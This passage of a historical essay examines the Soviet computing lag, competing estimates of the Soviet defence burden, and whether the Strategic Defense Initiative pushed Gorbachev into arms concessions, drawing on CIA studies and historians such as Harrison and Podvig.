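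The ministries also guarded information for their own reasons. In the 1960s Soviet researchers proposed a national computer network to manage the whole economy. The idea alarmed Washington, where Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in October 1962 that cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage" by 1970. When the government computerised management in the 1970s, each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, to avoid sharing its data and decision-making power. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s.

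The United States and its allies tried to widen the gap by restricting sales of technology with military uses to communist countries, through a committee called COCOM. Some restricted technology still got through. In the 1960s the Soviet Union secretly acquired IBM System/360 computers, and the CIA found that illegally obtained presses and test equipment had made larger memories possible in the Ryads developed after 1974. Bulgaria bought Western recording heads for its disk drives, some legally and some illegally.

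In 1985, CIA analysts listed nine causes of the Soviet lag, and export controls were not among them. The controls may still have mattered, because the same analysts thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could close a particular gap, at least for a time. Controls on such sales probably hurt more than controls on software, since anyone with one copy of a program could make more. But the Yerevan plant, a complete factory delivered with extensive documentation, failed to produce much.

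### Fear of computers

The list did include officials' fear that people could use computers against the regime, and that having many computers in the country would weaken the state's control of information. The CIA thought this fear restricted access to computers and first-hand knowledge of them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of blocking would predict this motive, since a personal computer and printer used for invoices could also produce political leaflets.

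But fear cannot explain most of the lag. The lag was longer in disk drives and mainframes than in microprocessors, even though a disk drive in a ministry's computer room posed no threat and a mainframe was easy to guard. Fear more plausibly helps explain why so few personal computers reached the public, though Soviet industry might have failed to make them in large numbers even with the party's full support.

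In 1985 the Soviet leadership was planning a national computer literacy programme, so it was not simply refusing the technology, but the timetable was slow. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* describes a preparatory stage from 1986 to 1990 and a main stage from 1991 to 2000, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

### What the armed forces had

The armed forces suffered less than everyone else. Military buyers had first choice of the better chips, and the CIA believed that high-priority projects, both military and civilian, had enough computers if they needed only a few. Ordinary industry and the East European allies went short. Politburo decisions on weapons had the force of law in the economy, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, so military planners could concentrate resources more easily than their American counterparts.

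Designers could also work around poor parts. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers to do the work of one on the American Minuteman. Individual computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard computers as a group. Soviet weapons were also generally simpler than American ones and needed less computing. CIA analysts could not tell whether the designers preferred simplicity or had lowered their requirements to suit the available computers, and guessed that both were true.

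Some tasks had no such workaround. Missile defence requires a huge number of fast calculations, and giving a commander a live picture of a battle requires rapid access to large stores of data. The analysts were reasonably confident that the lag in high-performance computing had delayed, weakened or prevented military systems of this kind, though they had little direct evidence.

The West threatened the Soviet Union, but it also made the lag easier to tolerate by supplying designs to copy. IBM spent about $5 billion developing the System/360, and by 1967 Soviet planners could see that this risky investment had succeeded. Western technology similarly saved Soviet weapons designers money and time. Without Western rivals, Soviet leaders would have felt less need for better computers, but they would also have had no IBM designs to copy. Copying may also have weakened the pressure for reform, since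 the leadership could get usable machines without giving factories and researchers more freedom.

### Warnings from the General Staff

Some senior officers doubted that this could go on. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, argued in a newspaper interview in May 1984 that new electronics were making non-nuclear weapons almost as destructive as nuclear ones. These new weapons relied on sensors to find distant targets, computers to process the data and small, tough chips to guide the missiles. The Soviet Union was weak in much of this technology, and its tank armies in Europe could lose much of their value.

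Ogarkov was apparently blunter in private. In 1992 the American journalist Leslie Gelb described a 1983 conversation in which Ogarkov told him that the Soviet Union could never catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. In Gelb's account, Ogarkov also said that the country could not make computers widely available, for reasons Gelb would understand. Gelb published the conversation only after the Soviet collapse had made it look prophetic, so the exact words deserve some caution. If he reported it fairly, the country's most senior professional soldier believed that military competition might require political change at home. The leadership removed Ogarkov from his post in September 1984, and his demands for more military spending are one suggested reason.

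The civilian leadership did act on computing. In 1983 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, founded a computing department there and said he was directing an accelerated supercomputer programme. In 1986 the government set up a state committee to coordinate the ministries' work on computers. Gorbachev called supercomputers a top priority in April 1987, according to *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*. These measures are good evidence of performance pressure, but they mostly added another coordinating body to a system that already had too many. The committee's chairman spoke of making tens of thousands of computers a year, when American firms were making millions.

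High-ranking officers wanted a much larger effort. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, later recalled a plan to build up microelectronics the way the country had built nuclear weapons. The state would merge existing research centres, create new ones, spend heavily and assign the best scientists to the work. So even in an emergency, the officers thought first of concentrating resources under central command, whatever Ogarkov may have told Gelb about political change.

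That method had produced hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles in the 1950s. But a country can be a nuclear power with a fairly small number of bombs, while it needs millions of chips. Making them requires pure materials from the ordinary industries that had let down the Yerevan plant. The earlier programmes had also drawn on a fast-growing economy. By the early 1980s that growth had ended, and many of the best scientists and laboratories were already working on weapons.

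## How heavy was the burden of the arms race?

A country's defence burden is its military spending as a share of national output. Estimates of the Soviet burden in 1980 run from under 3% to over 17%, and one disputed document implies more than 20%. Many Soviet leaders did not know the true figure. The higher it was, the more the Soviet Union gave up to keep pace with its rivals.

### Hidden spending and artificial prices

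In the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet government announced a defence budget of 17 to 18 billion roubles every year, while its forces kept acquiring new missiles, ships and tanks. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the White House, called the published figure "patently false". Two former defence officials, Yuri Masliukov and Evgeny Glubokov, later explained the deception, as Harrison reports in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003). Accountants had moved the cost of weapons and military research into the budget for developing the civilian economy, so the published total covered little more than the running costs of the armed forces. The aim was to influence arms control talks.

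The secrecy also kept information from Soviet leaders. Masliukov wrote that until 1988 only a small circle knew the totals, and that it excluded some Politburo members. Gorbachev recalled that Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister until 1984, had a near monopoly on such information, and that even Politburo colleagues were not supposed to question him. Leaders who lacked the totals could see shortages in civilian industry but could not weigh the cost of the arms race. Secrecy intended to mislead the West thus also weakened the pressure that an expensive rivalry might have put on the leadership.

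Even full access to the Soviet accounts would not have settled how heavy the burden was, because officials set the prices. Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar, estimated that the armed forces paid about 34 billion roubles for weapons in 1988. Including subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers, he put their cost at about 79 billion.

The real burden of defence is whatever the country could have had instead. In a competitive market, the labour and materials in a ten-dollar gun could make about ten dollars' worth of butter or wrenches, so the gun's price is a fair measure of the sacrifice. But the CIA economist Rush Greenslade points out in *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union* that Soviet industries differed so much in efficiency that the sacrifice depended on where the resources would have gone. When Khrushchev cut the army in 1955 and sent a similar number of people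 to farm new land in the east, the country gained far more output than the soldiers had cost. A missile laboratory's engineers might have achieved much less in a badly run civilian ministry.

### Counting weapons and pricing them

The CIA disregarded the published budget. Its analysts used intelligence to count Soviet troops, missiles, aircraft and ships, multiplied each number by an estimated price and added up the results. They called this the building-block method. They knew few of the prices the Soviet armed forces paid, so for equipment that made up about 40% of total spending, they estimated what each item would have cost the Pentagon and converted the dollars into roubles, using ratios from a sample of similar goods.

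The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) put the burden at 6–8% of GNP, which the agency raised to 11–13% in May 1976. According to Noren, about 90% of the increase came from better information on prices and costs, and very little from finding more weapons. Soviet forces were about as strong as the CIA had thought but cost the country much more.

Other researchers started from Soviet economic statistics. William Lee, who had left the CIA and become one of its fiercest critics, took the output of the machinery industries, subtracted the civilian uses he could identify and treated most of the rest as weapons. This method magnifies errors in the civilian estimate. If output is 100 and civilian use is 80, overestimating civilian use by 5 cuts the military remainder by a quarter. Lee's results were still close to the CIA's, as Harrison's comparison for 1980 shows.

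| Source of the estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high | 107 | 17.3% |
| William Lee, high | 106 | 17.1% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, low | 96 | 15.5% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| William Lee, low | 93 | 15.0% |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, on the basis revealed in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9% |
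| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

The estimates near 8% are probably too low. Masliukov and Glubokov acknowledged that the accounts revealed in 1989 left out items such as investment in arms factories, which would have raised that year's burden from 8.6% to 10%. Subsidised weapons prices would explain more of the gap. The estimates between 13% and 17% are more believable because they come from both weapon counts and economic statistics, though Harrison notes that nobody has confirmed the assumptions behind Steinberg's. In 1985 the CIA put the burden at about 14% in the Soviet Union and 7% in the United States. If that is roughly right, the Soviet population was giving up about twice as large a share of its output as the American population, despite being much poorer.

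### The Konoplev report

In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of thirteen typed pages. They appeared to be a secret report on defence spending, dated 7 January 1981 and signed by Boris Konoplev, the party chief of Perm, a region with a large arms industry. Wiles decided to wait ten years, or until someone could confirm the contents, before publishing them. He died in 1997, and Harrison published the figures in 2003.

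The report puts defence spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion roubles, over 50% more than the highest estimate in the table. Harrison removed items that Western accounts would exclude, such as military pensions and construction, and was left with 138 billion. That is 22–25% of GNP, depending on how one values output. Germany and Japan had burdens of 23% and 22% in 1939, when Germany was starting a war in Europe and Japan was already fighting in China.

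There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion roubles in each of three successive years, and upkeep of the armed forces takes exactly 40% of the five-year total, which is too tidy for real accounts. Harrison suspects that the defence ministry gave Konoplev's staff only rough percentages, which they turned back into roubles. A second reason is that most of the excess over the official figures released later is in upkeep, especially of the strategic missile forces, while specialists expected to find hidden costs in weapons production.

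Harrison scored the document's authenticity at 21 out of 40, giving it 7 out of 10 for originality, 6 for completeness, 8 for resemblance to other official papers and 0 for corroboration. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that when he took office he found the military was taking 20% of GNP, but Harrison could find no basis for that number either. A burden above 20% is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

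### The cost of matching a larger rival

Some of the Soviet burden came from having a smaller economy than the United States. The United States spent about 6% of its output on defence in 1973. Brooks and Wohlforth use a figure of 57% for the Soviet economy's peak size relative to the American economy. At that size, matching American spending would have cost 6 ÷ 0.57, or about 10.5% of Soviet output.

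| Situation | Rival's burden | Relative size of economy | Burden of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6% | 57% | 10.5% |
| Smaller economy | 6% | 40% | 15.0% |
| Starting point, after ten years of growing one point a year more slowly | 6% | 52% | 11.6% |
| Starting point, but the rival spends more | 7% | 57% | 12.3% |

In the decade before Gorbachev took office, American output grew about one percentage point a year faster than Soviet output. By this arithmetic, that gap adds only about one percentage point to the Soviet burden over ten years. An American decision to raise defence spending from 6% to 7% of output would add nearly two points, and could do it much faster. Slow relative decline was therefore a smaller military problem for Moscow than either the initial difference in the size of the two economies or a deliberate American build-up.

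The CIA study of 1975 objected to calculations of this kind because the Politburo spent roubles, not dollars. Soldiers and weapons were cheap in the Soviet Union compared with food and clothing, so the same forces took 7% of Soviet output in rouble prices and 10% in dollar prices. The objection applies especially to the 15% in the table, which combines a relative size of 40%, from valuing both economies in roubles, with an American burden of 6%, measured in dollars. In dollars throughout, the Soviet economy was 70% as large as the American one, and matching American military spending would have taken about 8.6% of Soviet output. The price revision of 1976 weakened the CIA's point by showing that Soviet weapons were not as cheap as its analysts had believed, but mixing two sets of prices is still a mistake.

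The Soviet Union also did more than match the American military effort. The CIA calculated in 1985 that Soviet military activities over the previous decade would have cost about 35% more than American ones at American prices. That comparison overstates the Soviet effort because it values poorly paid conscripts at American wages. Still, some Soviet forces faced China, and others reflected how much superiority the generals wanted in Europe, so we cannot attribute the whole burden to the need to keep up with the United States.

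### A model of exhaustion

In 1985 the economist Murray Wolfson proposed a model of how an arms race might break the weaker side. In Harrison's version, the Soviet economy must at minimum invest enough to replace worn-out equipment, let people consume enough to keep them loyal and working, and maintain enough military force to deter an attack. The first two requirements grow roughly in line with the Soviet economy, but the third depends on American military spending. If that spending grows faster than Soviet output, the three requirements will eventually add up to more than the economy can produce.

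To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Soviet output is 100, investment and consumption together need at least 85, and deterrence needs 12. That leaves 3 to spare. If output and the civilian minimum grow by 2% a year while American military spending, and with it the cost of deterrence, grows by 3%, the margin disappears in the 23rd year. A sudden 25% increase in American spending would use it up at once. Soviet leaders would then have to let factories decay, let living standards fall below what people would tolerate, or accept that they could no longer deter an attack.

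Harrison finds the model attractive in hindsight but doubts that it explains what happened. Such limits have seldom been sharp in practice. Between 1941 and 1944, for example, Germany tripled its war production and kept investing in new plant, even as its people consumed less and its cities were heavily bombed. A government that passes one of these limits usually faces gradually increasing trouble rather than sudden collapse.

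The collapse also came at the wrong time for the arms race alone to explain it. In the late 1980s Gorbachev decided that the country needed less military force to be safe, and cut defence to leave more for investment and consumption. In the model this should have relieved the economy, but output began to collapse in 1990 anyway. The relief may have come too late, or the cuts themselves may have done damage. Noren reports that machinery production fell when factories had to change their priorities abruptly mid-plan. But then the harm came from the way the government changed course and from its other economic policies.

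Gorbachev's choice also shows that the military minimum was partly a matter of judgement. Soviet leaders decided how many tanks they needed to deter an attack, and American spending did not fix the number. Earlier leaders with thousands of nuclear weapons could have decided on fewer tanks.

### How much of the slowdown did defence cause?

Military spending can make a country poorer without slowing its growth. If the money comes out of household consumption, living standards are permanently lower but can keep rising at the old rate. If it comes out of investment, growth should slow for a time and then recover, because each new machine is worth more when machines are scarce. Harrison argues that Soviet planners in effect fixed the military and investment budgets first and left households with the remainder. If so, the arms race worked directly against any pressure to share.

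The long-term figures do not point to defence as the main cause of the slowdown. On the CIA's later estimates, which Noren gives in 1982 prices, the burden fell from 24% of GNP in 1951 to 14% in 1959, then stayed between 14% and 16% until 1990. Growth slowed greatly after 1960 while the burden hardly changed. Harrison mentions that a steady burden could still have done increasing harm if Soviet industry found it hard to replace workers with machines. It would then have needed an ever larger share of output for investment just to keep growing, and a fixed military share would have left less and less room for it.

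In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), cited by Brooks and Wohlforth, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. Harrison cites their further finding that growth across countries tends to rise with defence spending when the burden is low and fall when it is high. This second finding suggests that a burden of about 15% was harmful. But the first limits how much defence can explain, because if the armed forces had slowed growth mainly by taking money from investment, allowing for investment should have removed much of the Soviet shortfall. Defence could still have held the economy back in other ways, such as by employing the best engineers, but these findings do not measure that effect.

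In its 1975 study, the CIA tried to estimate the burden directly by simulating a Soviet economy that had kept defence at 6% of GNP from 1951 to 1971 and moved the savings mainly into industry and construction. Annual growth rose only from 6.1% to 6.4%, or to 6.2% with an alternative equation, but the main simulation left output in 1971 about 5.5% higher. Over the whole period, Soviet households consumed an extra 418 billion roubles' worth of goods and services, slightly more than the entire economy actually produced in 1971. The simulation used the low estimates of military costs from before the 1976 revision, so it probably understates the loss.

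The burden also fell unevenly across the economy. In 1985 the CIA estimated that weapons purchases were no more than 7% of GNP but took over a quarter of all machinery output. In 1970 about 90% of Soviet integrated circuits went to the armed forces. These were the goods that civilian industry most needed to modernise. Greenslade was sceptical that such shortages explained much, because planners could have relieved them over time by shifting funds, yet productivity growth went on falling. Military factories worked better than civilian ones partly because they had a demanding customer who could reject bad work and first claim on supplies, which planners could not have given to every factory.

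### Did the leaders care about the cost?

The CIA's study of April 1975 concluded that Soviet leaders had not acted "as though costs have been a major factor" in their military decisions. They had kept weapons programmes well funded through the farming and chemical industry troubles of the early 1960s and the bad harvest of 1972. The analysts noted one possible exception, the large troop cuts of the late 1950s, but Khrushchev also had military reasons for those. The analysts admitted that they had little direct evidence of what Politburo members thought and were inferring it from the members' actions.

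The study appeared thirteen months before the CIA raised its estimate, so it greatly understated the burden. Correcting that mistake strengthens the study's conclusion about the past, because Soviet leaders had kept buying weapons at a much higher cost than the analysts realised. Expense therefore did little to restrain the Soviet Union for most of its military build-up.

The study's forecast that costs would probably not constrain the Soviet Union much in future looks worse. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in 1975 and stayed level until 1984. The CIA did not recognise that growth had stopped until 1982, and its analysts were unsure of the reason. They suggested that designers had struggled with more advanced weapons, that transport bottlenecks had held up production, and that the leadership had chosen to put more money into modernising industry. Only the last explanation would mean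 that Soviet leaders were responding to the cost.

Gorbachev gave the clearest statement of this burden by a Soviet leader eleven years after the study. In October 1986, while preparing to meet President Reagan in Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union had to prevent a new stage in the arms race. Otherwise it would lose, because the race was "already at the limit of our possibilities". Holloway, in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, quotes these words from notes by Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, and the National Security Archive (2006) dates them to 4 October.

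Gorbachev had a reason to exaggerate. He wanted his colleagues to accept large concessions, and some of them were warning him not to use that word with the Americans. Chernyaev, who took the notes, had urged him to make bold proposals. The country also had not reached a physical limit, since by Noren's account military spending grew faster in Gorbachev's first three years than it had before.

His claim makes more sense as a judgement about the years ahead. In 1985 the CIA expected that planned new weapons could raise Soviet defence costs by up to 4% a year for a decade, while the economy might grow by only 2% a year. At those rates, defence would rise from 14% of GNP to 17% in ten years, and the armed forces would absorb nearly a third of all the growth in output. Output grew faster in the early 1970s, so the leaders could increase military spending and still have much more left for everyone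 else than they would with 2% growth.

Gorbachev also wanted to re-equip civilian industry, but the machinery for that came from the same sector that made weapons. The CIA's *Briefing by the Office of Soviet Analysis to the SSCI* (1987), given to the Senate intelligence committee, described arms control as his preferred way to ease this conflict, since an agreement would also slow American programmes and give him grounds for refusing his generals. The analysts still expected Soviet weapons purchases in 1986–90 to be about 10% higher than in the previous five years, but Gorbachev cut them sharply after 1987.

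## Did the Strategic Defense Initiative force a change of course?

The new stage in the arms race that Gorbachev wanted to prevent in October 1986 included weapons in space. On 23 March 1983, President Reagan had asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Some historians and former officials credit it with ending the Cold War.

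In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, recalls helping to write a five-year, $25 billion research plan to inform a later decision on whether to build a missile defense. The defense was meant to hit some Soviet missiles as they climbed, others in space and the rest near their targets. Researchers considered lasers, particle beams, small interceptors and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. All the beam weapons needed major advances in science and engineering.

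### Why a shield alarmed Moscow

Soviet leaders feared that SDI would take away their ability to retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 warheads and its enemy can shoot down 900. If the country fires everything, 9,100 get through and the defence hardly matters. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 9,000 warheads on the ground, 1,000 are left to fire back and only 100 get through. A defence that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore make striking first more tempting. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence analysts applied the same logic to Soviet missile defences. Both governments had accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricting such systems.

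Soviet officials also feared that the new weapons, which they called "space-strike weapons", could attack the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have paid too little attention to this fear. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that lasers in orbit could deliver a disarming first strike almost instantly. The worry had some basis, since two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had calculated a month earlier that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city in minutes. But physicists who briefed the State Department in 1986 thought lasers a poor way to start fires and much less useful than nuclear weapons, so American officials saw no reason to negotiate about them. Gorbachev replied, in effect, that no government could stake its survival on another's good intentions.

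### The argument that SDI worked

Peter Schweizer made the best-known case for SDI's success in his book *Victory* (1994). According to Publishers Weekly's review, he drew on interviews with Reagan's advisers, KGB generals and Politburo members to argue that the administration had worked since 1982 to exploit Soviet economic and political weaknesses. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger believed that American innovation could itself strain the Soviet economy, and American Heritage's reviewer accepted that he had used SDI to do this.

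The argument is roughly that SDI moved the arms race to a field in which the Soviet Union would probably lose. The Soviet Union could keep up in a contest over numbers of missiles, because its factories were good at making them. Missile defence in space needed fast computers, precise optics and sensitive detectors, which American industry made better. Once Soviet leaders understood that they would probably lose, the argument goes, they had to make concessions abroad and reforms at home. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge".

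Some Soviet evidence supports this. A briefing paper for Gorbachev's meeting with Reagan in October 1986, which Holloway published, rated the two countries about level in ground-based missile defence but said the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defence. It attributed the lag to weaknesses in small computers, optics and pure materials, a shortage of test facilities and a late start. According to a record from *Der Spiegel* that National Review reprinted, Gorbachev told the Politburo on 8 October that "we will be finished" if the Americans forced a second arms race on the country.

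If Schweizer is right, the Soviet leadership first recognised that it could not win the race and then gave way. We can check this order against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who advised the party's secretary for the defence industry. The journalist David Hoffman discovered the papers at the Hoover Institution in California, and Podvig used them to reconstruct how the Soviet arms industry responded to SDI.

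### From indifference to a shopping list

Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's speech at once, but their arms industry hardly reacted. The government's Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none of them concerned the American proposal. SDI did not formally exist until January 1984, which makes this less surprising. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but these steps continued a campaign that began before the speech.

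Some writers also credit SDI with bringing Soviet negotiators back to the arms talks they had left in November 1983. The two governments agreed in November 1984 to resume them. Podvig finds that the main Soviet positions had not changed between those dates, and that the United States gave way instead by agreeing to discuss space weapons alongside missiles.

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked a group under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical. They had spent much of the 1970s on Terra-3, a programme to destroy warheads with lasers, and the state had ended it in 1978 because the lasers did not perform well enough. But internal reports also recommended more research on beam weapons, which helped the ministries that wanted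 to build them.

On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the party's Central Committee and the government gave those ministries what they wanted by approving two large research programmes. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defence, including the A-135 system around Moscow, its planned successors and a scheme to protect missile silos by throwing metal rods into the path of incoming warheads. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered space-based defence and anti-satellite weapons. The programmes aimed to have the technology for a multi-layered missile defence ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed one, with no commitment to build it.

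Much of this apparent Soviet SDI was old. The government had first approved the Moscow system and its successor in 1978. SK-1000 also contained nearly every Soviet satellite and rocket programme then under way, including the Mir space station, which had little to do with missile defence. Podvig suspects that industry bundled the programmes together to protect their funding. M. I. Gerasev, a researcher at a Moscow institute that studied the United States, later recalled "plenty of zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms" and expected money for their projects.

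Soviet political leaders worried about the cost of the arms race and the danger of missile defences, but in the summer of 1985 they had no alternative plan. They therefore first responded to the American challenge by giving the arms industry more of what it already wanted.

### The bargaining at Reykjavik

Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. He offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and test space-based defences only in the laboratory. By the second afternoon they were discussing whether to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit. He offered to share SDI technology, and Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. They left without an agreement.

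People who think SDI worked can cite what Gorbachev offered, and people who think it got in the way can cite the result. Podvig takes the second view and finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. That seems too strong, since Gorbachev made his cuts conditional on those limits. But the briefing paper that Holloway published explains this condition in a way that fits Podvig's account. It reasons that cutting Soviet missiles while American defences grew would make a first strike easier, so the cuts were safe only with the limits. Gorbachev also had other reasons to want the cuts. In January 1986, nine months before the meeting, he had publicly proposed abolishing nuclear weapons.

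The same paper also recommended holding the United States to the treaty to gain time for similar Soviet work and for countermeasures. The technological lag therefore influenced the Soviet bargaining position, but it led to a demand for delay before any retreat. The retreat began on 30 October, when the Politburo discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) argues that the concession came too late for a deal, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his closest aides.

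### A laser station falls into the Pacific

Skif was a Soviet plan from 1976 for a laser in orbit that would attack satellites. By 1984 it had produced no hardware, because nobody had a laser suitable for use in space. The July 1985 decisions nevertheless called for a flight as early as 1986, even if the spacecraft was only a mock-up. The result, Skif-DM, was 37 metres long and weighed about 80 tons. Engineers later gave it a radar, a low-power laser and a set of targets that it would release and track. Industry leaders hoped Skif-DM would prove they could build such systems and so justify the rest of the programme.

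After Reykjavik the same flight risked embarrassing Gorbachev, who was asking Reagan to keep weapons tests out of space. In February 1987 the state commission in charge cancelled the tracking experiments. By Yonas's account, Gorbachev arrived at the launch site in May and announced that there would be no launch, then changed his mind after an evening briefing from Oleg Baklanov, the head of the Soviet space industry. The new Energia rocket worked well on 15 May, but a guidance fault left Skif-DM pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. Work on the next version had stopped by September, without any formal decision to end it.

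Yonas guesses that Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory" at Reykjavik mainly to restrain his own arms makers. Yonas writes as if the launch of Skif-DM came shortly after the summit, but it came seven months later. Still, Skif-DM was nearly complete by the time of the summit, and Podvig's evidence also suggests that the leadership doubted it could control the arms industry.

### Cheaper answers

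Soviet scientists had argued for years that decoys and similar countermeasures could defeat a missile shield. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the armed forces and industry to speed up work on them. They presented two programmes the following July, and the leadership approved both soon afterwards.

| Programme | Approved | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Defend Soviet territory and missile silos from the ground |
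| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Develop space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons |
| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | August 1987 | Help Soviet missiles survive an attack and get past American defences |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | 1987 | Destroy the satellites on which American defences would depend |

Protivodeystviye included heat-absorbing coatings and faster-burning engines, which would give American lasers less time to hit a rising missile. Designers also planned to spin missiles so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They studied giving the largest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that one target would become eight during the climb. Most of these measures used known technology.

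Soviet officials put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5% of D-20 and less than 1% of SK-1000. These figures understate the relative cost of the countermeasures, because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme, while Kontseptsiya-R covered only the attack on satellites and not the changes to missiles. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost estimates are unreliable. But the difference is so large that blinding or dodging an American shield would probably still have cost far less than building a Soviet one.

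In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. He and Reagan signed that treaty in Washington in December. When Reagan said there that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead, adding, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

Podvig attributes the change to the leadership's new confidence in countermeasures. This is somewhat harder to support because Gorbachev dropped the condition several months before the two programmes were approved. However, a memorandum of 27 January 1987 in Kataev's papers already described many of the measures. It also covered the case in which both sides halved their forces and the United States then abandoned its treaties. The leadership could therefore have been confident in the countermeasures before Gorbachev dropped the condition.

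Another explanation credits Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December 1986. In February 1987, with Gorbachev in the audience, Sakharov told a Moscow forum that linking missile cuts to SDI was a mistake. Westwick doubts that one speech changed national policy, and shows that the change was only partial, since Soviet negotiators continued to link SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. By then Washington had reduced its commitment to SDI and turned from beam weapons to small interceptors that could not hit targets on the ground. The last Soviet concession may therefore have owed as much to SDI's decline as to Soviet confidence.

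### Did SDI frighten Gorbachev into concessions?

Six days after warning that a second arms race would finish the country, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Americans were wrong to think an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union. The minutes of that meeting, on 14 October 1986, also record him saying that defence funding should stay as it was and asking for special attention to a response to SDI. He was now defending a failed summit, so this remark is no more neutral than the earlier one.

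He also said on 14 October that an agreement would have helped economic development, and that this was "the main thing". Podvig finds that moving resources to the civilian economy did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. But Kataev worked for the part of the party apparatus that oversaw the arms industry, so his papers may understate how much the economy mattered to Gorbachev.

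Later testimony doesn't settle the question. Velikhov called the idea that SDI brought about the Soviet collapse "a kind of a historic injustice", while ASCF, an American advocacy group, reports that the former foreign minister Aleksandr Bessmertnykh credited SDI with speeding Soviet decline. General Gareev claimed that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an X-ray laser in the 1970s and was ahead of the Americans in many areas, but the 1986 briefing paper dates the first such Soviet tests to 1980 and puts the Americans ahead.

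Soviet spending does little to support Schweizer's argument. Most of the Soviet response consisted of existing projects or paper studies, and Podvig finds no evidence that it added substantially to an already heavy defence burden. Gorbachev's words before Reykjavik support the view that he acted on what he expected a race to cost, but at that point SDI was blocking the agreement he wanted. The treaty came in 1987, after his government had found a response it could afford and become less afraid of the programme. Fear of a race in space helps explain Gorbachev's hurry in 1986, but the concession on SDI is easier to explain by that fear having faded.

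### The arms lobby benefits first

Schweizer treats the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker that compared its strength with America's and gave in. According to Kataev's papers, SDI at first helped the Soviet officials who wanted more weapons. They could ask for money to match it, and doubtful leaders found it hard to refuse while the United States was going ahead. Podvig concludes that SDI mostly emboldened those who benefited from the arms race. It also did not lead Moscow to see its missiles as a bad investment, since Soviet engineers set about making them better at penetrating missile defences.

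Soviet restraint followed about two years later, and SDI alone did not produce it. Gorbachev had asked his advisers in March 1986 whether they should be so afraid of the programme, but he needed an alternative to the industry's plans. Negotiations with Reagan offered one, and scientists outside the arms ministries could challenge claims about what the Americans would soon build. Gorbachev also replaced much of the Defence Ministry's leadership in 1987. Under a general secretary who trusted the ministries more, the same American programme might have led to a longer arms race.

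The industry could still win arguments after that. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel IS-MU, a new anti-satellite weapon, to strengthen its negotiating position. The weapon's supporters replied that the country might need it to destroy SDI satellites, or could use it as a bargaining chip. The armed forces accepted it for service in April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

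## What did Soviet citizens see of Western living standards, and what did it change?

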